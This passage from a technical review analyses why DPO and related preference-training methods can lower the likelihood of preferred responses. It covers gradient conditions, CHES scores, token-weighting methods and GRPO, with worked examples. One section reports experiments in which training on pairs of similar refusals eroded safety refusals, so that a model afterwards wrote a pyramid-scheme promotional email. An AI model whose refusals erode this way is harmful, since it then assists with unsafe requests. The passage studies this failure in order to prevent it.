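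The calculation also gives each position its own scores, and the change in the shared opening's log-probability is exactly zero only under that assumption. When positions share a last layer, the opening's gradients still cancel out of the update, but the update can change the opening's log-probability. It raises the chosen word's score and lowers the rejected word's in every context that resembles the one where the responses differ. If the chosen word was a strong candidate at an earlier position where both responses use another word, that other word loses probability. Yuan and colleagues show that this can happen even when the responses differ only in their last token. The chosen last token becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, as intended, but with a long enough opening the side effects can outweigh this and lower the log-probability of the whole preferred response, or raise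 that of both responses.

In this account, the preferred response's likelihood falls through many small decreases. That would not explain the one large drop per response that Im and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though small decreases may have contributed to it.

### Sentiment labels in four formats

The GPT-2 experiment, in which the model learned to label the sentiment of tweets, was a test of this theorem. Yuan and colleagues wrote the responses in four formats:

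| Format | Response for a positive tweet | Words after the differing word |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | Positive | 0 |
| Short suffix | Positive sentiment | 1 |
| Long suffix | Positive sentiment based on my judgement | 5 |
| Prefix and suffix | It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement | 5 |

After supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, the chosen response had become more likely only in the single-token format. Its likelihood fell with the short suffix and fell further with the long one, as the theorem predicts. The cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients soon turned negative for single tokens, but it was positive with the short suffix and higher with the long one. In the fourth format, the gradients for the words "positive" and "negative" had a negative cosine, while those for the words common to both responses were strongly aligned, some with a cosine close to 1.

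The ordering is good evidence that shared endings matter, but there is a problem with the theorem's explanation of it. The gradient condition tests the sum of the first-order changes of all the tokens in a response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that neither suffix format violated the condition, and suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose, but the theorem rests on the same approximation. If the condition held, the first-order losses on the suffix were too small to cancel the gain on the label, so something the one-pair calculation omits must have contributed to the observed fall. A plot of each word's log-probability during training would show whether the suffix words are the ones that fall.

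### Training on selected tokens

If shared tokens cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to leave them out of the loss. Yuan and colleagues sketch such a method, Sparse Preference Optimization, which gives each token a mask $m$ of 1 (keep) or 0 (ignore):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_i m_w^i\, \delta_w^i - \sum_i m_l^i\, \delta_l^i\Big) + \lambda \Big(\sum_i m_w^i + \sum_i m_l^i\Big)$$

Here $\delta^i$ is the change in token $i$'s log-probability since the start of training. The mask is 1 wherever a learned weight exceeds a threshold, and training adjusts these weights along with the model. The last term adds $\lambda$ to the loss for each token kept, which is intended to leave only the tokens that distinguish the two responses. Yuan and colleagues proposed this loss but did not test it.

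One possible weakness is that the mask is trained with a loss that rewards a wide margin. In the three-word example, each shared token lowers the log-likelihood of the chosen response by 0.06 and that of the rejected response by 0.12, which widens the margin by 0.06. Training would tend to keep such tokens unless the penalty for keeping them were high enough to exclude them.

In *SparsePO*, Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) built and tested a related method in which a small network uses the reference model's hidden states to give each token a weight, often exactly zero. One set of weights, the reward mask, scales each token's contribution to the reward. A second set, which can be the same as the first, scales the penalty for drifting from the reference model. When they trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, the reward mask excluded about 80% of tokens at the start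 and, in some runs, only 20% by the end. They suggest that the mask first selects the most informative words and then broadens to include others. This broadening would also be expected if most tokens can contribute something to the margin. On reasoning tasks, the method gained up to 2 percentage points over other preference losses. But it is designed to control which tokens may drift, so these gains are only indirect evidence about the chosen response's likelihood.

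Another option is to keep every token in the loss and support those most at risk of losing probability. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) work on extracting structured records from text as JSON, a format full of brackets and repeated field names. They build each rejected response by making one realistic mistake in the correct record, such as a wrong label, so the two are nearly identical. The theorem suggests that the probability of a shared bracket in such pairs should barely move, because the model can predict it almost perfectly, whereas a label in a later record is uncertain and could lose much more.

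TAB-PO adds a term to the DPO loss that raises the probability of every chosen-response token with a probability below 0.87. Fodeh and colleagues tested it on six models with PV-Miner, a dataset of messages between patients and clinicians. They scored the main labels by F1, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels found. After DPO, four of the six models scored below their SFT starting points, one of them by 5.1 points. DPO-Positive, which guards against lowering the likelihood of the chosen response as a whole, scored within 1.5 points of DPO on every model. TAB-PO raised all six models above their starting points, by 1.3 to 6.6 points.

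In an ablation on PV-Miner, raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced performance by 0.2 points, while lowering it to 0.25 reduced performance by 19 points. Because the added term is in effect more supervised fine-tuning on the uncertain parts of correct answers, some of the gain may come from that extra training and not from preventing a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. Fodeh and colleagues plot where the term is active, how the gradient divides among kinds of token, and the margin, but they don't plot the chosen log-probability itself.

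### Weighting rejected tokens by their gradients

Masks try to find the tokens that matter for the preference. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, measure instead how much harm it would do to push each rejected token down. A rejected answer usually contains a good deal that is right, such as correct arithmetic before a wrong conclusion, and DPO penalizes all of it. GAW-PO leaves the chosen response as it is and multiplies each rejected token's term in the loss by a weight $w_t$. For one step on one pair, the chosen response then changes by

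$$\Delta s_w \approx C\Big(\|g_w\|^2 - \sum_t w_t \langle g_w, g_t\rangle\Big)$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient of rejected token $t$. Tokens with a positive inner product should therefore have small weights. The procedure computes the weights once, before training:

1. Attach a small adapter to the SFT model as a measuring instrument. It has about 160 million parameters, taken from the largest components of the model's weight matrices, because a separate gradient for each token over all 7 billion parameters would cost too much.
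2. For each pair, add up the gradients of the chosen tokens, dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this correction, a few surprising tokens would dominate the sum.
3. Average these sums over the whole dataset to get a general preferred direction.
4. Take the inner product of each rejected token's gradient with its own pair's direction and with the general one. The larger of the two is the token's score, $s_t$.
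5. Divide by the largest absolute score in the response and set $w_t = \sigma(-s_t / \max|s|)$.

Full DPO training then runs with the weights fixed. One differentiation pass gives the inner product of every token's gradient in a response with a given direction, without storing a gradient for each token. Computing the weights took about 63 GPU-hours, compared with 40 for one training run.

The input to the logistic function lies between -1 and 1, so every weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even the token that conflicts most with the preferred direction keeps less than three quarters of its DPO penalty, and the average weight was 0.489. GAW-PO therefore roughly halves the total push on the rejected response, much as a loss with a $d_w/d_l$ of about 2 would, and shifts what remains toward the conflicting tokens.

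The three-word example can separate the two effects. Let the probabilities at the differing position be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), with the first word in the chosen response and the second in the rejected one, and let 17 shared tokens follow as before. Using only the pair's own direction to set the GAW-PO weights, one step gives:

| Update | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | -0.02 | -3.04 |
| Only the differing token kept | +1.00 | -1.00 |
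| Every rejected token weighted 0.489 | +0.80 | -0.67 |
| GAW-PO weights | +1.28 | -0.06 |

Halving the downward push on the rejected response is enough to make the preferred response's likelihood clearly rise instead of fall. Using the gradients to choose the weights raises it further, but here the rejected response's likelihood barely changes.

Dutulescu and colleagues found a similar division in practice. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Lowering DPO's $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference model. Ordinary DPO did best at a $\beta$ of around 0.02 and lost almost all its ability at 0.002, while GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.8, at 0.002. At that setting, giving every rejected token the same weight of 0.489 scored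 45.7, and random weights scored 44.5. Most of the recovery at that setting therefore came from reducing the weight on rejected tokens overall, and GAW-PO's choice of weight for each token added 2.1 points. More than half of those 2.1 points came from one coding benchmark, HumanEval+, where GAW-PO scored 75.4 and uniform weights scored 62.4.

The comparison at the usual $\beta$ of 0.1 is weaker evidence. GAW-PO averaged 42.0, DPO 41.0 and the best of the other methods 41.3. GAW-PO had the top score on eight benchmarks, but on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it fell below the SFT model. The runs also used different learning rates, 10⁻⁵ for GAW-PO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for DPO. In the experiments that varied $\beta$, both methods used the higher rate, and they performed alike at large values of $\beta$. The learning rate could therefore account for much of GAW-PO's one-point lead over DPO.

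Individual weights mostly look sensible. In one pair, the prompt required a bare JSON array, and the rejected response wrapped it in code-formatting marks. The opening mark received a high weight and the closing mark a lower one. In another pair, where the prompt did not forbid such marks, the opening mark received a low weight. A method that compares words without their context could not make this distinction. However, the results are benchmark scores, which don't show whether the chosen responses became more likely.

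### Where edit distance fails as a predictor

These methods all work within a pair, but a developer might also want to predict which pairs will make the chosen response less likely. Edit distance is easy to compute but may predict this poorly, because it ignores where the responses differ and how confident the language model is. For example, when two responses differ by one token, the theorem's simplified model shows that the chosen response becomes more likely if that token comes last, but may become less likely if a long, uncertain ending follows it.

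Razin and colleagues tested this by ranking the pairs in two public datasets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by edit distance adjusted for length. They took subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, from most to least similar, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B with DPO on each subset separately. The ranking did not predict whether the chosen responses became less likely. On UltraFeedback, the chosen responses became more likely in almost every subset, and the few decreases were small.

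This is strong evidence against using edit distance to sort ordinary preference data, but weaker evidence against the mechanism Pal and colleagues described, because the responses in ordinary pairs may seldom be similar enough to show it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that, in a sample of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the two responses had on average only 18% of their tokens in common.

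They also built two datasets in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the rejected response and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, produced the chosen one. In the first dataset, GPT-4-turbo lightly revised the rejected response, and in the second it wrote its own. The revised pairs shared 43% of their tokens and the others 24%, yet the likelihoods of the responses followed very similar paths in training. The revisions still changed about 1,100 characters on average, so these pairs are also far from the one-token case.

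Discarding similar pairs could also throw away the best data. The revised pairs produced the strongest model that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained, although they used a loss that explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, not DPO. When two answers differ in few ways, the model is less likely to learn an irrelevant difference. *DCRM* (2025) proposes a measure of pair quality based on this principle. A pair scores higher when the gap in reward is large and the edit distance and difference in log-probability under the reference model are small.

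Edit distance also can't distinguish between pairs of one-token responses, because the two responses always differ by exactly one token. Yet the chosen token became less likely in Razin and colleagues' one-token experiments. In their UltraFeedback test, the CHES score did predict the fall in the preferred response's likelihood. This score compares the model's internal representations of the two responses instead of their wording.

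## How similar internal representations lower the preferred response

A language model's output layer scores every possible next token using the hidden state $h$, which Razin and colleagues call a hidden embedding. Each token $z$ in the vocabulary has a vector $W_z$, called its token unembedding, and its score is the inner product $\langle W_z, h\rangle$. A token is therefore likely when its unembedding aligns with $h$ better than the other tokens' unembeddings do.

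Razin and colleagues attribute the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to the geometry of these vectors. To simplify the mathematics, they treat the hidden embedding of every possible text as a separate parameter that training can change directly. In a real network, training changes hidden embeddings only through the weights of the layers that compute them, so changing one also changes others. They also assume infinitely small training steps, so the theory gives the direction in which each log-probability moves at a given moment, but not its value at the end of training.

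### One-token responses over 100 steps

That distinction matters for the single-prompt experiments with one-token answers. The prompts come from Persona, a dataset of statements. Razin and colleagues first fine-tuned each model with supervision for one pass over suitable one-word answers, then trained it with DPO for 100 steps in each run, with $\beta = 0.1$.

When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. This is the largest fall between an earlier step and a later one, not the change over the whole run. "Yes" started much lower than 0.99, since it gained 0.53 on average in the first five steps. It later lost nearly all of that probability to other spellings. By step 100, "yes" with a leading space had gained 0.69 and "yes" without one had gained 0.26.

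The harmful shifts were short-lived. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" rose by 0.40 on average in the first five steps. By step 25, almost all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a space in front. In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell temporarily from 0.65 to 0.44, but ended the run 0.84 higher than it began. The formal definition of likelihood displacement compares the start and end of a run, so it excludes the Gemma-2B case.

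The early steps may still be the relevant ones in practice, because developers seldom train on the same pair more than a few times. A recovery at step 25 of a single-prompt run may come too late to help.

The base version of Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" over "Yes" without any supervised fine-tuning first. The probability of "Sure" dropped from 0.99 to almost zero, and by step 25 the probability of "certain" had risen by 0.93. "Sure" had recovered by step 100. IPO also caused drops in the preferred response's probability, though several were small.

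### Why one theorem predicts a rise and the other a fall

Yuan and colleagues prove that a chosen response of one token must become more likely. In their theorem, only the output layer trains and the hidden state stays frozen. The model starts by dividing its probability equally among $M$ tokens, which include the chosen and the rejected one. The gradients then satisfy

$$\langle g_w, g_l\rangle = -\frac{1}{M}\|h\|^2, \qquad \|g_w\|^2 = \|g_l\|^2 = \frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2$$

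The inner product is negative, so the gradient condition holds, and the chosen token rises while the rejected one falls.

This seems to contradict the experiments, but the conflict disappears once the update is split into two parts. Write $W_+$ and $W_-$ for the unembeddings of the chosen and the rejected token, $p_+$ and $p_-$ for their probabilities, and $\bar W$ for the average of all unembeddings, each weighted by its token's probability. In the output layer, a DPO step adds a multiple of $h$ to $W_+$ and subtracts the same multiple from $W_-$. If the hidden embedding can move too, the step adds a multiple of $W_+ - W_-$ to it. The chosen log-probability then changes by

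$$\Delta s_w \approx C\Big[\underbrace{(1 - p_+ + p_-)\,\|h\|^2}_{\text{output layer}} \;+\; \underbrace{\langle W_+ - \bar W,\; W_+ - W_-\rangle}_{\text{hidden embedding}}\Big]$$

The output-layer part is never negative, because $p_+$ cannot exceed 1. Yuan and colleagues cover the case of equal starting probabilities, where this part equals $\|h\|^2$. Razin and colleagues prove the same result for any starting probabilities, so the two papers' results are consistent for a model whose hidden embeddings are fixed.

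The hidden-embedding part has no such guarantee. Moving the hidden embedding along $W_+ - \bar W$ would raise the chosen token's likelihood fastest. DPO instead moves it along $W_+ - W_-$, the direction that best separates the chosen token from the rejected one. If the angle between these directions is more than 90 degrees, the move makes the chosen token less likely.

A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show this. Let the hidden embedding be (0, 0.69) and the chosen token "No":

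| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Output-layer part | Hidden-embedding part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (2, 1) | 0.50 | +0.36 | -0.50 | -0.14 |
| Never (rejected) | (4, 0) | 0.25 | -0.60 | -5.50 | -6.10 |
| Yes | (-2, 0) | 0.25 | -0.12 | +6.50 | +6.38 |

One can read the first coordinate as a measure of how negative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so subtracting its unembedding from that of "No" gives a vector, (-2, 1), that points away from negativity. Moving the hidden embedding in that direction lowers "Never" sharply, as intended, but it also lowers "No" a little and raises "Yes" a lot. The margin grows by almost 6, so the loss falls. If the hidden embedding had been frozen, "No" would have gained 0.36.

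The same reasoning explains why probability can shift to a token of opposite meaning. Outside the pair, the tokens that gain most are those whose unembeddings have the largest inner product with $W_+ - W_-$. This difference can be nearly orthogonal to $W_+$, the chosen token's unembedding. Razin and colleagues split the difference into a component along $W_+$ and one orthogonal to it, and the orthogonal component was longer in all six combinations of model and token pair that they measured. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, its length was 3.14, compared with 0.16 for the component along "No".

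These lengths show that unrelated tokens can become more likely, but not which ones will or how far the chosen token will fall. Gemma-2B had the most uneven split, yet "No" fell by only 0.21, compared with 0.84 in OLMo-1B, where the split for the same pair was 2.26 to 1.62.

It is also uncertain how the two parts balance in a real network. The theory gives the output layer and the hidden embedding the same learning rate, but in a real network the weights of many layers move the hidden embedding together, so its share of the change could be much larger or smaller than the formula suggests. A direct test would repeat the single-prompt runs with everything frozen except the output layer. Under both theories, the likelihood of "Yes" should then never fall, but neither paper reports such a run. In the GPT-2 experiment, a one-word sentiment label did become more likely, but this result doesn't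 resolve the uncertainty because the chosen token's likelihood may rise or fall when the hidden embedding can move.

Training on other prompts in the dataset also changes the likelihood of a pair's preferred response. For one-token responses, the effect of another pair on this pair's preferred token is a coefficient times the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings. Razin and colleagues found that every such inner product was positive in the part of Persona they used, so the sign of the coefficient determines whether the other pair raises or lowers the token's likelihood. The coefficient is negative when the other pair rejects the token that this pair prefers.

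The coefficient can also be negative when the pairs share no tokens. Suppose this prompt's chosen token is "Yes" and the other pair prefers "Sure" to "Certainly". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.2 and "Certainly" 0.05 after this prompt, the coefficient is 0.05 - 0.2 = -0.15. Training on the other pair then shifts probability toward "Sure" and makes "Yes" less likely. This is one cause of the interference between pairs that Kim and colleagues call semantic spillover.

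### The CHES score

Several papers attribute the fall in the preferred response's likelihood to similarity between the preferred and dispreferred responses, but they measure that similarity with different metrics, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes. Razin and colleagues derive their metric by extending the analysis to longer responses, and in the extended analysis a different layer causes the fall.

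If the two responses differ from the first token on, every later hidden embedding belongs to only one of them. Because the theory treats these embeddings as separate parameters, changing those of the rejected response has no effect on the chosen one. But both responses share the output layer at every position, so when the update lowers a token's score in one context, it also lowers that score in every context with a similar hidden embedding. The output layer, which could only help a one-token response, is therefore the main source of interference between long ones.

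In the theory, this interference is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the chosen response and one in the rejected response. Each term is the inner product of the two hidden embeddings times a coefficient, which is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at those positions. A prediction error is the gradient of the token's log-probability with respect to the scores. A second sum, which compares the chosen response with itself, has the opposite effect.

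The coefficients can lie anywhere between -2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of them were positive on average, across three models and two datasets, and they simplified the expression by setting them all to 1. The result is the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_{k} h_k^w,\; \sum_{k'} h_{k'}^l \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_{k} h_k^w \Big\|^2$$

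where $h_k^w$ and $h_{k'}^l$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score means more similar responses and, according to the theory, a larger fall.

The CHES score has the same form as the gradient condition, in which the likelihood of the chosen response falls when $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_w\|^2$ is positive. CHES replaces the gradients with summed hidden embeddings. The two are similar because the output-layer gradient of a response is the sum, over its tokens, of each prediction error multiplied by the corresponding hidden embedding.

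Suppose the chosen response has two tokens with hidden embeddings (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the rejected response has three with (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 1). Both responses start with the same embedding because it depends only on the prompt. The embeddings sum to (2, 1) for the chosen response and (3, 2) for the rejected one. The inner product of these sums is 8 and the squared length of the chosen sum is 5, so the CHES score is 8 - 5 = 3. If the judge had preferred the longer response, the score would have been 8 - 13 = -5.

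The example also shows that the score depends heavily on length. The two responses consist of the same vectors, so the difference between the high and low scores comes only from the extra token. Razin and colleagues therefore define a length-normalized version that replaces the two sums with averages. It gives 0.08 for the original labels and -0.11 for the reversed ones, a much smaller gap.

Setting every coefficient to 1 ignores how confident the model is in each token. In the earlier three-word example, the model gave a shared token a probability of 0.8 after the chosen wording and 0.6 after the rejected wording, which makes the coefficient for that pair of positions 0.12. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98, the coefficient would be only 0.0003. CHES assigns both cases a coefficient of 1, even though the interference from the uncertain token is 400 times as strong. The score should therefore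 exaggerate the danger in pairs that share long, predictable passages.

### Ranking ordinary preference pairs

Razin and colleagues tested CHES with the same procedure that edit distance had failed. They scored 5,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and a set of human-ranked pairs from AlpacaFarm. Scoring requires one pass of the model over the data and no training. They then trained on subsets from different points in the CHES ranking.

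On UltraFeedback, the higher a subset's CHES score, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, without exception. It fell severely in subsets with high scores and rose in those with low scores. Results on AlpacaFarm and with IPO were similar. A simpler measure, the inner product of the two responses' last hidden embeddings, did no better than edit distance, so using the model's internal representations is not enough by itself to predict these changes.

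Part of this success may come from length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings from the two responses were positive on UltraFeedback, so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. Razin and colleagues' examples from the two ends of the ranking fit this pattern. One high-scoring pair has two tutorials on braiding hair, and the preferred one is 268 tokens long while the rejected one is 564. In a low-scoring pair, the preferred response is a 508-token recipe for crab bisque and the rejected one is a 16-token stub.

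The paper omits an obvious comparison, a ranking by difference in length, and uses the length-normalized score only in the later refusal experiment, so it is unclear how much the representations add to a simple token count. Length may also be a cause and not just a confounder, since a longer rejected response tends to have a larger gradient.

### Refusals that turned into compliance

The most serious consequence appeared when Razin and colleagues tried to train models to refuse more unsafe requests. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generate two answers to every unsafe prompt they took from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred response. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose between them. They then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs for one pass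 through the data.

Both models already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. When asked to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused twice in nearly the same words, but after training it wrote the email.

On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's dropped from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates dropped by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Nothing in the data rewarded compliance over refusal. As with "No" and "Never", when both answers refuse, the difference between them has little to do with refusing, and lowering the probability of one can lower refusals in general.

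As expected, pairs with two refusals, or with two answers that complied, tended to have higher length-normalized CHES scores than pairs with one of each. Razin and colleagues also trained on each kind of matched pair separately, and refusal rates fell both times. The result for pairs of refusals is stronger evidence that similarity lowers refusal rates, since training on two harmful answers might encourage compliance for other reasons.

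They compared three ways to prevent the damage. One kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Another kept all the pairs but added a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. The last replaced the data with pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer, written by a variety of models and labelled by people. The preferred responses' average log-probability changed as follows:

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
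|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | -59.2 | -48.1 |
| DPO with a fine-tuning term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores | -45.7 | -27.7 |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering and the fine-tuning term both prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering raised the refusal rate more, even though it made the preferred responses much less likely and the fine-tuning term made them more likely. Filtering seems to have worked by changing where the lost probability went. When a pair contains one refusal and one harmful answer, the update makes harmful answers less likely, so the probability that the preferred refusal loses can go to other refusals.

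The average in the table may overstate the drop in likelihood with filtering. If it covers the whole training set, most of its responses come from pairs that the filtered run never used.

A larger problem for the comparison is that training on fewer pairs also means fewer updates. The full dataset has about 370 pairs, so 5% is about 18. With the batch size of 32 that Razin and colleagues give, one pass over 18 pairs is a single update, while one pass over the full set takes about 12. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again, which could be due to either the worse pairs or the additional updates. Training on a random 5% of the pairs would have separated these explanations, but the paper reports no such run. Shorter training cannot be the whole explanation, since a model that had barely changed would not refuse more than before.

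A lower learning rate could also explain the success of the human-labelled pairs, because those runs used 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁶. The rate for each dataset was the largest at which the loss still went down. The unfiltered runs were therefore near the limit of stable training, and a lower rate might have done less damage.

### Filtering on general instruction data

Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES would help with ordinary instruction following. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine the related question of whether developers should discard difficult pairs, meaning those whose two responses received nearly the same quality rating.

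Pang and colleagues keep the difficult pairs but train on them differently. Their method, MixDPO, sorts pairs by the gap in ratings, trains with DPO on those with large gaps, then switches to supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses of the rest. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs fell below their threshold. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't push down a rejected response, so it cannot cause the interference that CHES is meant to detect. MixDPO consistently beat DPO on three benchmarks. On one of them, AlpacaEval 2, fine-tuning on the difficult pairs worked better than discarding them.

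To support the method, they trained on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of difficulty, and results worsened as the rating gap shrank. They suggest displacement as the reason, but the experiment doesn't show this, because they plot the loss, the margin and how often the model ranks the pair correctly, not the likelihood of the preferred response. A small rating gap also doesn't mean that two responses have similar representations. Two essays with the same rating can have almost nothing in common, while a perfect solution and a failed one can differ by a single digit.

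### The same interference in reinforcement learning

The analysis also applies to reinforcement learning methods that make bad answers less likely. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) study Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers use to train reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1. The model writes several answers to a question, and the update makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. Unlike DPO on an old dataset, GRPO trains on answers the model has just written.

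For each mathematics question, they generated eight answers, took one GRPO step from the same starting model, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. Many correct answers barely gained, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model a significant portion became less likely. They call this lazy likelihood displacement, which includes small gains as well as falls. When they removed the downward push on wrong answers, the correct ones generally gained much more, so using freshly generated answers does not by itself prevent the interference.

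The questions with the smallest gains tended to have wrong answers that were almost right, such as a nearly complete solution or the correct result in the wrong format. This agrees with the theory of Deng and colleagues, which compares the hidden embeddings of correct and wrong answers much as CHES does but keeps the coefficients for prediction error. With these coefficients, they can score individual tokens and reduce the penalty on those that most harm the correct answers. With this change, their models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters improved on mathematics benchmarks.

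Entirely removing the downward push on wrong answers lowered Qwen-Math-1.5B's average performance by 1.3%, even though correct answers typically gained more likelihood per step without it. For some questions, correct answers gained more when the wrong ones were pushed down.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) finds the same effect in models that learn to use search tools over several turns. Its theorem gives two conditions that make correct responses lose likelihood: similarity between the embeddings of correct and incorrect responses, and a low probability for the incorrect response. The less likely a wrong token already is, the larger its prediction error, and the harder the update pushes against everything that resembles it. CHES leaves out the second condition by setting the coefficients to 1.

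## Why pushing the rejected response down has the larger effect

DPO gives equal weight to the upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one. The downward push nevertheless has the larger effect, because rejected responses often contain tokens to which the model already gives little probability. Several papers attribute the fall in the chosen response's likelihood to this kind of imbalance. But three of them derive the imbalance from the loss itself, and it cancels once the derivation is carried through to the model's parameters.

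### A ratio of two probabilities

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, rewrite the loss in terms of two ratios:

$$x_1 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Each compares a response's current probability with its probability under the reference model. Both start at 1, and a value of 0.5 means that the response has become half as likely. For one pair, the loss and its derivatives are

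$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{x_1^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_1} = -\frac{1}{x_1}\cdot\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_2} = \frac{1}{x_2}\cdot\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

Apart from their signs, the derivatives differ only in the first factor, so the derivative for the chosen response is $x_2/x_1$ times the size of the one for the rejected response. This ratio is below 1 whenever the margin is wider than under the reference model. In the first worked example, where the chosen log-probability fell by 10 and the rejected one by 23, the loss is about 440,000 times as sensitive to $x_2$ as to $x_1$. From a purely theoretical analysis, Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO lowers the probability of bad responses faster than it raises that of good ones.

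They also use the derivatives to explain why DPO depends on good supervised fine-tuning. If both responses start out unlikely, for instance, the loss mainly pushes the rejected one down further. But they plot these starting positions with both reference probabilities set to 1, which in effect removes the reference model. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts at $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, regardless of how good the fine-tuning was.

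Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, derive a similar ratio from the raw probabilities. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative for the chosen response shrinks to zero and the one for the rejected response grows without bound, provided $\beta$ is below 1. They infer that DPO drastically lowers the rejected response's likelihood, degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and disperses probability to responses outside the dataset.

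One illustration uses a small network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. Four of the ten appear in the data as chosen responses, four as rejected ones and two not at all. The network initially gives each of the eight responses in the data a probability of 0.12. Under DPO, the chosen responses first became more likely and later less likely, while the two unseen ones gained probability. The effect was milder than when some responses in the data started at 0.02, to represent data that the model would rarely write itself.

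### Why the ratio cancels

A training step changes parameters, and the same step moves a small probability by less than a large one. The gradient of a probability is that probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Multiplying each derivative above by its own ratio therefore gives the derivative with respect to the log-probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_w} = -\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_l} = +\frac{\beta x_2^\beta}{x_1^\beta + x_2^\beta}$$

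DPO's update gives equal weight to the log-probability gradients of the preferred and rejected responses. If two responses have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the loss may be 500 times as sensitive to the second probability, but a step that changes both log-probabilities by 0.01 also changes the second probability 500 times less.

The ratio also depends on an arbitrary choice of units. At the start of the worked example, where the log-probabilities are -50 and -52, the ratio is 1 when computed from reference-relative probabilities and about 7.4 when computed from raw probabilities. The model, the pair and the update are the same in both cases, so neither value can determine which way the likelihoods move.

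In their appendix, Yan and colleagues calculate the gradients with respect to the scores of individual tokens and find that the chosen and rejected gradients are on the same scale. They maintain that the imbalance still matters over a whole generated sequence, but they don't derive how. They also argue that training a separate reward model avoids the problem, because the derivatives with respect to its two rewards are equal. But the derivatives with respect to DPO's implicit rewards are equal too. Their argument compares derivatives with respect to rewards for the reward model with derivatives with respect to probabilities for DPO.

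The late fall in the small network must have a different cause. If each prompt had its own ten scores, every DPO step would raise the chosen score, lower the rejected one and leave the rest alone, so the chosen response's probability could only rise. But the network shares its weights among the prompts, so an update for one prompt can lower the probability of another's chosen response.

### Unlikely tokens have longer gradients

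With equal weights, the remaining sources of imbalance are the lengths of the two gradients and their overlap, the quantities in the gradient condition. The lengths do depend on probability. In terms of the scores, the squared length of the gradient of token $t$'s log-probability is

$$(1-p_t)^2 + \sum_{j \neq t} p_j^2$$

Suppose a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The gradient lengths are 0.48, 0.97, 1.11 and 1.16. Pushing the least likely token down therefore moves the scores more than twice as far as pushing the most likely one up. Unlike the derivatives in the previous argument, these lengths never exceed $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41, however unlikely the token becomes.

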